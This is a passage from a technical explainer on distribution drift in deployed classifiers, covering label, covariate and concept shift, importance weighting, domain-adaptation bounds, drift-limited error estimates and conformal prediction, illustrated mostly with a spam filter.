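Label shift can also raise or lower the error rate. Last year this filter missed 8.5% of spam and blocked 1.7% of legitimate mail, and 48% of all mail was spam. If that share rises to 80%, the error rate rises to 7.2%, and if it falls to 10%, the error rate falls to 2.4%. Label shift doesn't change the error rate of a classifier that misclassifies the same percentage of each class. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate two classes whose inputs cluster around points four standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between the points misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so the error rate is still 2.3% after the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%.

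An error rate of 7.2% is harmful if the tolerance is 2 percentage points and harmless if it is 3, so the definition's usefulness depends on the tolerance the developer chooses. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance or a fixed limit on the error rate, and any bounded measure of loss. When the important class is rare, the developer should track its miss rate separately. If phishing makes up 1% of the mail, a rise in its miss rate from 10% to 60% adds only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

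When the distribution keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the average error rate since deployment with the original one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. This average responds slowly to late changes. After eleven months at 5%, an error rate of 14% would have to last four months before the average exceeded 7%. Comparing each month separately with the original rate would show harmful drift in the first month at 14%.

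### Odd inputs, faulty sensors and adversaries

A single odd input is not drift. If one in 100,000 of a company's emails last year was in Icelandic, another one this year is consistent with the same distribution. Ten in the next 1,000 emails would be strong evidence that the distribution has changed. Schlimmer and Granger described this as a problem for any learner, which has to determine whether a failed prediction is noise or the start of drift.

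A broken sensor or data pipeline causes drift if the fault persists, because the distribution describes the inputs as the classifier receives them. Suppose a software update strips out all links before the filter counts them. Every email then appears to have no links, the filter lets everything through, and its error rate rises to 48%, the share of spam. The probability of spam given no links has risen from 2% to 48%, so this is concept shift as well as a change in the inputs, even though senders have not changed their emails. Storkey uses the name "domain shift" for such changes in measurement, which include a change of units. The remedy is to repair the pipeline, since retraining would only fit the filter to the fault. But a fault already present when the developer collected the training data is not drift. A classifier can learn from a rain gauge that has always leaked at the same rate,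 even though it reads too low.

Adversaries cause drift when they make a lasting change to a share of the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that someone trying to get around a classifier can produce any kind of shift. If spammers removed all the links from a quarter of the spam emails that now have more than five, the filter's error rate would rise from 5% to 16%. Spam would make up 21% of the emails without links, up from 2%, so this would be concept shift. Unlike a seasonal change, this shift is a response to the classifier, and replacing the filter may prompt another shift.

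### Predictions that change the data

A classifier's own predictions can also cause drift. Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 60 of them would develop it without early treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 cases, only 30 patients develop sepsis. The share of correct alarms falls from 60% to 30%, although the classifier flagged the same patients. This is concept shift, because patients with the same measurements now develop sepsis less often. If it raises the overall error rate beyond the tolerance, it also counts as harmful drift, even though the patients are better off, because the definition measures only how well the predictions match what happened.

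In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this kind of feedback "performative prediction". They showed that if the data react weakly enough to the classifier, and the loss satisfies certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a classifier that is best for the data it brings about. Another classifier might still do better on the different data it would bring about.

Predictions can also determine which labels anyone sees. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this problem in credit scoring, where applicants rejected by the current model are missing from the next model's training data. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 5% of those approved default, while 30% of those rejected would have defaulted. The next training set then has a default rate of 5%, while the rate among all applicants is 12.5%. The current classifier faces no drift, because the applicants are the same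 as before. But the next classifier's training distribution will differ from its deployment distribution from the start.

### Hosted models that change

Many companies use a model that runs on a provider's computers. If the provider changes the model, its answers can get worse even though the inputs and their labels stay the same. The definition of drift covers only changes in the data, so this is not drift. It violates a different premise of the test-set guarantee, which is that the classifier in use is the one the developer tested.

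In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Both versions of each model were given the same questions, with the same correct answers, so data drift cannot explain either change.

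It is less clear that GPT-4 lost an ability. In June it called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is the right answer for half of such a test. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023), Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suggested that only its default answer had changed and that it may never have been checking for primes. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50% in March, but a rule that calls a number composite if its last digit is even or 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84%. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

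A change in a hosted model can still cause drift for a classifier that takes the model's output as input. If a company uses a hosted model to summarise each email and trains its own filter on the summaries, an update to the hosted model changes the filter's inputs.

A developer can check for such changes by rerunning the same labelled test, which requires no new labels. Small or intermittent faults can escape this check. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, all bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, which degraded answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai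 or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that Anthropic had said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Bugs degraded answers without any such change, so an unchanged version number does not guarantee that a classifier still behaves the same way.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug would have been hard to find even with a test run on the affected service. If every misrouted request had failed, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points at first, which is less than Hoeffding's margin even for a test of 10,000 questions.

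## Why unlabelled data cannot show the error after drift

A month after deployment, a developer typically has the filter, last year's labelled emails and thousands of new emails without labels. She can use the new emails to see how the inputs have changed, but not to work out the new error rate, because the same change is compatible with very different error rates.

### One change in the inputs, many possible error rates

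Suppose the filter uses a single feature with two values. Value A means someone at the company has written to the sender before, and value B means nobody has. Last year half of the mail was spam, and 90% of legitimate mail and 30% of spam had value A, so 60% of all mail did. The filter lets A through and marks B as spam. It misses the spam with value A, which is 15% of all mail, and blocks the legitimate mail with value B, which is 5%, so its error rate is 20%.

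Next month the share of A falls to 42%. The new error rate depends on what stayed the same.

| Kind of drift | What stays the same | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 25% of A and 87.5% of B is spam | 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5% = 17.75% |
| Label shift | A applies to 90% of legitimate mail and 30% of spam | 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 30% = 26% |
| Concept shift | Neither of these | anything from 0% to 100% |

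Under label shift, the share q of legitimate mail must satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.42. This gives q = 20%, so spam has risen from 50% to 80% of the mail. Under concept shift, the filter might make no errors, if all mail with value A is now legitimate and all mail with value B is spam, or it might be wrong on every message, if the reverse is true.

The unlabelled data are the same in all three cases, with 42% A and 58% B. Collecting a million more emails would only make the estimate of the 42% more precise. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the drift is harmful if it is label shift, but the filter has improved if it is covariate shift.

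Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation. Label shift alone can only produce a share of A between 30% and 90%, so a fall to 20% would have ruled it out. But no mix of A and B can rule out covariate shift, because the shares of spam within A and within B could stay the same under any mix.

### When the error rate can be identified

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if the developer knows the exact distributions of last year's inputs and labels and of next month's inputs, she can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment only if her assumptions about the drift leave a single possibility for p(y|x) there, where p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input.

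If she knows how common each input is and how likely each label is for it, she can calculate any classifier's error rate. For the converse, suppose two possibilities remain, as in the example. The share of spam within A is 25% under covariate shift and 57% under label shift. A filter that also blocks A has an error rate 21 points higher than the current filter's in the first case and 6 points lower in the second. At least one of the two filters must therefore have a different error rate in each case, so no method can be right about both filters in both cases.

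The comparison also shows that estimating every classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. The current filter is the best available under covariate shift, but under label shift the company would do better to block everything.

The proposition concerns methods that must work for any classifier. For one particular filter, the developer needs only the error rate, and assumptions can sometimes determine it without determining p(y|x). In an example from Garg and colleagues, the inputs of two classes follow overlapping bell curves. If the classifier is a cut-off, covariate shift and label shift give the same error rate at some point on the scale, because the difference between the two rates goes from negative to positive as the cut-off moves from one end to the other. Garg and colleagues overlook this and state that the two rates differ for every classifier.

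This slip doesn't affect their main conclusion that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of drift. The A/B example also supports that conclusion. Each practical estimator relies on an assumption about the drift, whether or not its designers state it.

### Reweighting the old test set

If the developer knows which kind of shift has occurred, she can correct last year's test results without labelling any new mail. The method is called importance weighting. It counts some test emails more heavily than others, so that the weighted test set resembles next month's mail. Under covariate shift, an email with input x gets the weight

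w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and the estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the misclassified emails, divided by the number of test emails. This works because x occurs in the test set with probability p_old(x). Multiplying by the weight turns that into p_new(x), and by assumption the labels of x have not changed. Under label shift, the weight is the ratio of the new to the old frequency of the email's class.

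Suppose last year's test set has 2,000 emails, and the filter missed 300 spam emails and blocked 100 legitimate ones.

- Under covariate shift, the weights are 0.42/0.60 = 0.7 for A and 0.58/0.40 = 1.45 for B. The errors add up to 300 × 0.7 + 100 × 1.45 = 355, or 17.75% of 2,000.
- Under label shift, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for spam and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for legitimate mail. The errors add up to 300 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 520, or 26%.

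Each calculation gives the right answer under its own assumption and is more than 8 points off under the other.

Importance weighting also requires overlap, which means that every input seen in deployment must have had some chance of occurring in the training distribution. Suppose a tenth of next month's mail has a third value, C, that never occurred last year, and the rest splits between A and B as before. Even if the developer knows this is covariate shift, the error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 26%, because there are no old emails with value C on which to measure the filter's errors. Under label shift, the requirement applies to classes, so a class missing from the old data can't be reweighted.

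Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If C made up 0.1% of last year's mail and makes up 10% of next month's, its weight is 100. A test set of 2,000 emails contains about two emails from C, and each one the filter misclassifies adds 5 percentage points to the estimated error rate. A standard rule of thumb divides the sample size by the average squared weight. By that rule, this test set gives an estimate about as precise as one from 185 unweighted emails.

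Reweighting loses more precision as the number of shifted features grows. In the original A/B example the average squared weight is only 1.135, so the loss is small. But if a filter uses 20 independent features and each shifts as much as this one, the weights multiply, and the effective size of a 2,000-email test set falls to about 160. With 40 such features it falls to about 13. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in many modern high-dimensional problems the training data do not cover the deployment inputs at all, so importance weighting does not apply. The weights must also be learned from data, and Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, warns that learning them input by input can take unrealistically large samples.

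Garg and colleagues tested a simplified form of reweighting that compares old and new data only by how confident the classifier is. This avoids the difficulty of comparing many features, but it assumes that predictions made with the same confidence are wrong equally often before and after the drift. On Amazon product reviews, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points. On altered photographs of living things, it was off by 11 points when they showed the same subgroups as the training data and by 27 points when they showed new ones.

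Developers also use importance weights to retrain a classifier for the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples with the same data, and this retraining succeeds completely in one and fails completely in the other. In terms of email, suppose each message has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and last year only the messages scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 were spam. The filter must block everything above some cut-off and let the rest through. Its best cut-off is 0.7, which wrongly blocks only the legitimate 10% of messages above 0.9. Next month, all mail scores above 0.9. If that mail is still legitimate, the old filter is wrong every time, and retraining on weighted data corrects it completely. If that mail is now spam, the old filter is always right and the retrained one is always wrong. The second case violates covariate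 shift, but developers cannot tell this from the unlabelled mail.

### The bound of Ben-David and co-authors

Instead of estimating the new error rate, a developer might settle for an upper limit that holds for every kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove one for problems with two classes. For every classifier h in a class H,

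deployment error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + ½·d + λ

The first term on the right is the error rate that an ordinary test set measures.

The second term contains the HΔH-divergence d, which measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that affect how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Half the divergence, ½·d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often a pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones.

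The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any single classifier in H, where joint error is the classifier's error rate on the training distribution plus its error rate on the deployment distribution. It is small only if some classifier in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. As with the surrogate networks of Bazinet and colleagues, the deployment error of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree in deployment. That rate is at most ½·d higher than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

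In the A/B example, H contains four filters, one for each way of treating A and B. Two filters that differ only on A disagree on 60% of the old mail and 42% of the new, so ½·d is 18 points.

| What happened | Test error + ½·d | λ | Upper limit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 38% | 37.75% | 75.75% | 17.75% |
| Label shift | 38% | 46% | 84% | 26% |
| Concept shift, filter always right | 38% | 20% | 58% | 0% |
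| Concept shift, filter always wrong | 38% | 80% | 118% | 100% |

The developer can calculate only the 38% from last year's labels and next month's unlabelled mail. The four cases differ only in λ, which depends on error rates in deployment, so estimating it requires labels from deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of those labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier. The developer could also use them to test her filter directly. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), Redko, Morvant and colleagues call λ a non-estimable term and list a term of this kind in most of the later bounds they cover.

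The bound is also loose because λ counts the unavoidable errors twice. Without drift, it would still give a limit of 60% for a filter that errs 20% of the time. Redko and colleagues describe a 2009 version by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh that avoids this double counting. In the A/B example, that version gives exactly 20% without drift and 35.75% under covariate shift, but 98% under label shift. It also contains a term that depends on deployment labels.

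### Estimating the divergence

The developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They mark last year's emails 0 and next month's 1, and train the classifier on both. If it misclassifies a fraction a of the old emails and b of the new ones, then ½·d is 1 − (a + b). In the A/B example, the best such classifier calls every A old and every B new. It misclassifies 40% of the old emails and 42% of the new, which again gives 18 points. The estimate is zero if the old and new emails are indistinguishable, and 100 points if the classifier separates them perfectly, in which case the upper limit is useless.

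The bound holds only if the second classifier is the best one in a particular class, which contains a classifier for every region where two filters in H disagree. Finding the best one usually takes too much computation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, and they note that this underestimates the divergence, whereas the bound needs an upper limit on it. Sampling error adds a further term, and keeping it below 5 points for the linear filter with 20 features takes about 4.3 million unlabelled emails from each period.

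They tested the approach on Amazon reviews by training each classifier to separate positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, then applying it to reviews of clothing. They assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise mean much the same for any product. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, so the limit on the error was higher than the error rate of guessing. But the classifiers made more errors on clothing when the distance was larger, so the distance was useful for comparing sources of training data, even though it could not guarantee an error rate.

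A more flexible class H makes the divergence larger. A neural network might distinguish last year's emails from next month's by the dates they mention, which are irrelevant to whether an email is spam.

### Why both terms are necessary

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without λ or the divergence, even under covariate shift.

In one of their examples, adapted here to email, the filter is a cut-off on message length. All of last year's emails were legitimate and had an odd number of characters, while all of next month's are spam and have an even number. Each group has 1,000 equally common lengths, which alternate with the other group's, so any range of lengths contains almost the same share of each group and ½·d is only 0.1 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, because no length occurs in both groups and so none changes its label. Yet the best filter for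 last year's mail, which lets everything through, is wrong on all of next month's. The bound remains valid because λ is close to 100%.

The result does not depend on the two periods having no lengths in common. If every length had a tiny probability in both periods, they would overlap and the result would barely change. The general proof, like that of the no-free-lunch theorem, pairs labelings that fit the same data. The two labelings here are opposite on every new input, so for every learner and every sample size, the error rate is at least 50% under one of them. A second construction shows that a small λ combined with covariate shift is also not enough if the divergence is large.

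### Why VC dimension cannot determine the sample size

Without drift, the VC dimension of a class determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012) shows that the VC dimension no longer determines this number when the labels come only from the old distribution, even under conditions that look very favourable.

Their class contains just two filters, one that marks everything as spam and one that marks nothing. Its VC dimension is 1, and one of the two filters makes no errors in deployment. Covariate shift holds, the HΔH-divergence is zero, and every input is at least half as common in the old data as in the new. A single labelled email from deployment would show which filter is right. Without one, the old and new samples together must contain at least

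√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|)

emails, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the tolerated error rate and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. With 5% for both, this is about 900 emails for 20 yes-or-no features and about 940,000 for 40.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose that half of all possible emails are spam, that last year's mail was spread evenly over all of them, and that next month's mail is either all spam or all legitimate. The learner can tell which only when a new email exactly matches a labelled old one. As in the birthday problem, such matches become likely once the samples reach about the square root of the number of possible emails.

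The difficulty remains even if we assume that similar emails have the same label. Redko and colleagues report a second theorem by Ben-David and Urner for d features scaled from 0 to 1. If emails with different labels are always at least 0.5 apart, the formula still applies with 3ᵈ in place of |X|, which gives about 53,000 emails for 20 features. However, Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the large sample can be unlabelled mail from deployment. In these settings, the number of labelled old emails again depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

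### Are the worst cases rare?

One objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems are not arbitrary. It applies here too, since the labels of all mail are unlikely to reverse within a month. In the experiments with Amazon reviews, it was plausible to assume that λ was small, and the classifiers behaved roughly as expected from the theory.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, address this objection by replacing the worst case with an average. They assume that each problem comes from a known probability distribution, so rare problems count for little. A problem consists of an old input distribution, a new one and a correct labeling that applies to both. The best possible learner gives each new email the most probable label given all the data. Dong and colleagues measure how uncertain the labels of the new inputs remain after the learner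 has seen the data, and prove a lower limit on the average error that rises with this uncertainty.

Suppose a tenth of next month's mail is of a new kind, and experience suggests an 80% chance that such a kind is spam. Blocking it is the best guess, and adds 2 points to the error rate on average. But in any one month it adds either nothing or 10 points, and it is impossible to tell which from unlabelled mail, however much there is.

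Covariate shift and label shift are both ordinary kinds of drift, so the A/B example does not depend on a rare worst case either. Their error rates differ by more than 8 points. If the developer considers them equally likely, her best estimate of the error rate is about 21.9%, which is about 4 points off whichever has occurred. When people try to get past the classifier, as spammers do, the cases it handles badly may become common because they get through.

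Knowledge of how a field usually changes can justify an assumption about the drift, but the new unlabelled data cannot provide that knowledge. A few labels can help a lot. Under covariate shift, 61% of next month's mail would be spam, compared with 80% under label shift. If those are the only two possibilities, labelling 50 random emails from that month and choosing the figure closer to their spam rate would identify the right kind of shift more than nine times out of ten.

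## Guarantees that hold when drift is limited

A developer cannot determine the error rate after drift from unlabelled mail alone. She can still prove a guarantee about next month's mail if she assumes a limit on the drift or accepts a guarantee weaker than a bound on the error rate.

### Drift with a maximum speed

Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ from one labelled email to the next, meaning that no event's probability, including the probability that the filter errs, changes by more than Δ. The developer estimates the current error rate from the filter's mistakes on the last r labelled emails.

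Her estimate can be off for two reasons. One is sampling error, the distance between the measured rate and the average true rate over those r emails. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent examples from different distributions, so this distance is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2r)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The other is drift error, the distance between that average and the current rate. The latest email's error rate differs from the current one by at most Δ, the previous email's by at most 2Δ, and so on, so the average differs by at most about rΔ/2. Together,

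|measured error − current error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2r)) + rΔ/2

A longer window lowers the sampling error and raises the drift error. Their sum is smallest at a window length of r = (ln(2/δ)/(2Δ²))^(1/3), where the sampling error is twice the drift error.

If Δ is 0.00001, the error rate can change by one percentage point per 1,000 emails. At 95% confidence, the best window is then about 2,640 emails:

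| Labelled emails used | Sampling error | Drift error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 points | 0.3 points | ±6.3 points |
| 2,640 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 5.0 points | ±6.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 50 points | ±50.4 points |

This method can't bring the margin below 4 points, however many older emails the company has stored. Labelling more of the incoming mail would help, because Δ is the drift between consecutive labelled emails. Ten times as many labels a day would cut Δ to a tenth of its value and reduce the margin to 1.8 points. A delay of 5,000 emails in receiving labels would widen the margin by as much as 5 points.

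The guarantee covers the filter's current error rate. Past labels can show that the chosen drift limit Δ was too small, but they can't rule out a sudden jump next week.

Developers rarely know Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method for choosing the window without it. The method starts with the latest case and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the error rate over the last r cases with the rate over the last 2r. If the two rates differ by no more than four times a limit on the sampling error, doubling continues. A larger difference must come from drift, so the method stops with a window of r cases.

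With high probability, the error of the resulting estimate is at most a constant factor larger than the bound for the best window. Mazzetto and Upfal also apply the method to training a classifier on drifting data, and prove that no algorithm can improve on its worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. The method can also keep old data that a fixed Δ would discard. For example, if the right label for a few newsletters keeps flipping, the distribution moves at every step but stays close to where it started, so the old data remains useful.

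This guarantee doesn't give the developer an interval, because its bound on the distance between the estimate and the true error rate depends on the unknown drift. The constants in the proof are also large. Suppose the filter's error rate climbs steadily by one percentage point per 1,000 emails. With those constants and 95% confidence, the window would grow to 32,768 emails before the method stopped, and the estimate would lag about 16 points behind the true rate. A developer could use a lower threshold, but the proof would no longer apply.

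Later work refines the approach. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive window to estimate a single model's error, and compares models by estimating the difference between their errors. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the window with wavelet denoising, a technique from signal processing.

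A developer can also limit how far the inputs drift in total instead of how fast they drift. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift and a maximum distance ρ between the old and new inputs. If the expected loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can rise by at most L·ρ. A program can compute a valid L from the network's weights, and the developer either chooses ρ or derives an upper limit on it from data. She can't check the covariate-shift assumption in the same way, and without it the bound needs another term that she can't determine from unlabelled data.

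### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, outputs a set of classes guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a company's classifier routes each email to sales, support, billing or legal, and gives a probability for each department. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

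1. Train the classifier, then set aside 999 labelled emails that it has not seen, called the calibration data.
2. Give each of these emails a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct department. A high score means that the right answer surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. For n emails and a tolerated miss rate α, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
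4. For a new email, output every department whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every department with a probability of at least 20%. An email with 70% for billing, 25% for support and 5% for the rest gets the set {billing, support}.

The proof assumes only that the 999 calibration emails and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. The new email's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 900 smallest. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad one will produce large sets.

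The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration samples and over new emails of every kind. If legal emails are rare, the sets can miss half of them and 5% of billing emails and still meet the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that no useful method can promise 90% for each individual input. A method that made this promise when predicting a number would need intervals of infinite expected length.

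It is also impossible to confirm in advance that calibration data are exchangeable with future cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) certifies limits on an image classifier's error rate among the images the classifier accepts, using calibration and test images that both come from CIFAR-10. The measured error was about 2% against a target of 5%, but the paper states that its experiments cannot verify the i.i.d. assumption.

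### Weighted sets for covariate shift

Suppose 80% of last year's mail was in English, and the sets missed the correct department for 5% of English emails and 30% of the others. The overall miss rate was 10%, as guaranteed. If half of next month's mail is in English and the miss rate for each group stays the same, the overall miss rate rises to 17.5%.

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this with the importance weights of the previous section. In the example, each calibration email in another language counts four times as much as an English one. The method adds up the weights in order of score, and the threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new email, whose score is set to infinity. With the correct weights, the sets again contain the truth at least 90% of the time, but they are larger.

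They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, where the output is an interval for the noise level instead of a set of classes. They split the data at random 5,000 times and simulated covariate shift by resampling the test cases.

| Test data and method | Share of intervals containing the truth (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
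| Covariate shift, known weights | 90.8% |
| Covariate shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage (the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the truth) varied more between splits when weighting was used than when there was no shift. A smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

The guarantee covers new cases from one particular deployment distribution, and the proof requires the true weights. In the last row, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. This worked well, but the data had only five input variables and the shift was a simple one they designed. Checking the covariate-shift assumption still requires new labels.

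The deployment distribution also must not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighted conformal prediction assumes the new distribution is fixed in advance. Spammers who adapt to the trained filter violate this condition, even if the labels of individual emails never change.

### How much coverage drift can cost

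Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how far coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. The developer gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which she must fix without looking at the data. For independent cases, coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2·Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

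If the distribution moves by at most 0.00001 per email and the company weights the latest 999 emails equally, coverage can fall by at most 1 point, to 89%. With 20,000 equally weighted emails, it can fall by up to 20 points, and with 90,000 the bound no longer guarantees any coverage. If each email instead gets 0.1% less weight than the next newer one, the loss is at most 2 points, however many old emails the company includes.

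Weighting does not weaken the coverage guarantee if there was no drift, because every d_i is then zero. But low weights leave less data for setting the threshold, which tends to make the sets larger. If every weight is zero, the set always contains every class, so it is always correct but useless.

The theorem makes no assumption about the data, but its bound depends on the distances d_i, which are unknown. Barber and colleagues call the result meaningless if the bound is very large, so anyone who relies on it is assuming that the weighted distances are small. A sharper version of the bound weakens this assumption because it depends only on how the scores change. Drift in features that the classifier ignores therefore does not loosen the bound.

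On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also recommends giving more recent data higher weights. The developer still can't tell in advance from either result whether drift will lower coverage or raise it, as can happen if the cases become more predictable.

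*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using unlabelled data from deployment. Without labels, the distribution of scores in deployment is unknown, so the method brackets it between two other distributions. This gives a range instead of an estimate, which is consistent with the impossibility results of the previous section. The range can be wide without prior knowledge of the shift.

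### Sets that adapt as labels arrive

If the developer learns the true class after each prediction, she can correct the sets as she goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the miss rate used to set the threshold:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

α is the miss rate the developer wants, α(t) is the target rate used for case t, and err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much α(t) changes after each case. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises α(t) by 0.05 points, so nine correct sets cancel one miss.

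In the routing example, a change of language raises the miss rate from 10% to 17.5%. If the sets miss at 1.75 times the method's target rate after this change, the method progresses on average as follows.

| Emails since the change | Rate aimed for, α(t) | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| 200 | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 5.8% | 10.1% |

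The adjusted target rate settles near 5.7%, since 1.75 × 5.7% is about 10%. The company has about nine more misses in total during the adjustment than it would at a steady 10%.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If α(t) falls below zero, the method outputs every class and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. If α(t) exceeds 1, the method outputs an empty set and must miss. So α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the misses can't outrun the target for long. After T cases,

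|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α(1) = 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 emails and 1.8 after 10,000. The method requires no assumption about the drift, but it does require the true class of every case.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak because, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, it holds only on average over the stream of data. By the same argument, a later stretch of 1,000 emails could have a miss rate of up to 30%. A useless method could also satisfy the guarantee by listing all four departments for 90% of emails and none for the rest.

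In practice the method did much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. They show results for four stocks on which the ordinary method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%. With a larger γ, the method reacts faster to drift, but the size of its sets fluctuates more.

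### Bounding the error with a second classifier

When no new labels arrive, a developer may still want a limit on the error rate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) replace the unknown term λ in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues with an assumption, and consider only pairs of classifiers that include the deployed one, h.

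Their disagreement discrepancy D(h, h′) is how often h and another classifier h′ disagree on new inputs, minus how often they disagree on old ones. An error is a disagreement with the true labels. If one fixed rule gives the true labels before and after the shift, the deployment error of h is therefore exactly its old error plus D(h, truth). The truth is unknown on new inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic" to agree with h on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ,

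deployment error ≤ measured old error + measured D(h, critic) + √((n + 4m)·ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n is the number of old examples and m the number of new ones. With 2,000 of each and δ = 1%, the last term is 7.6 points.

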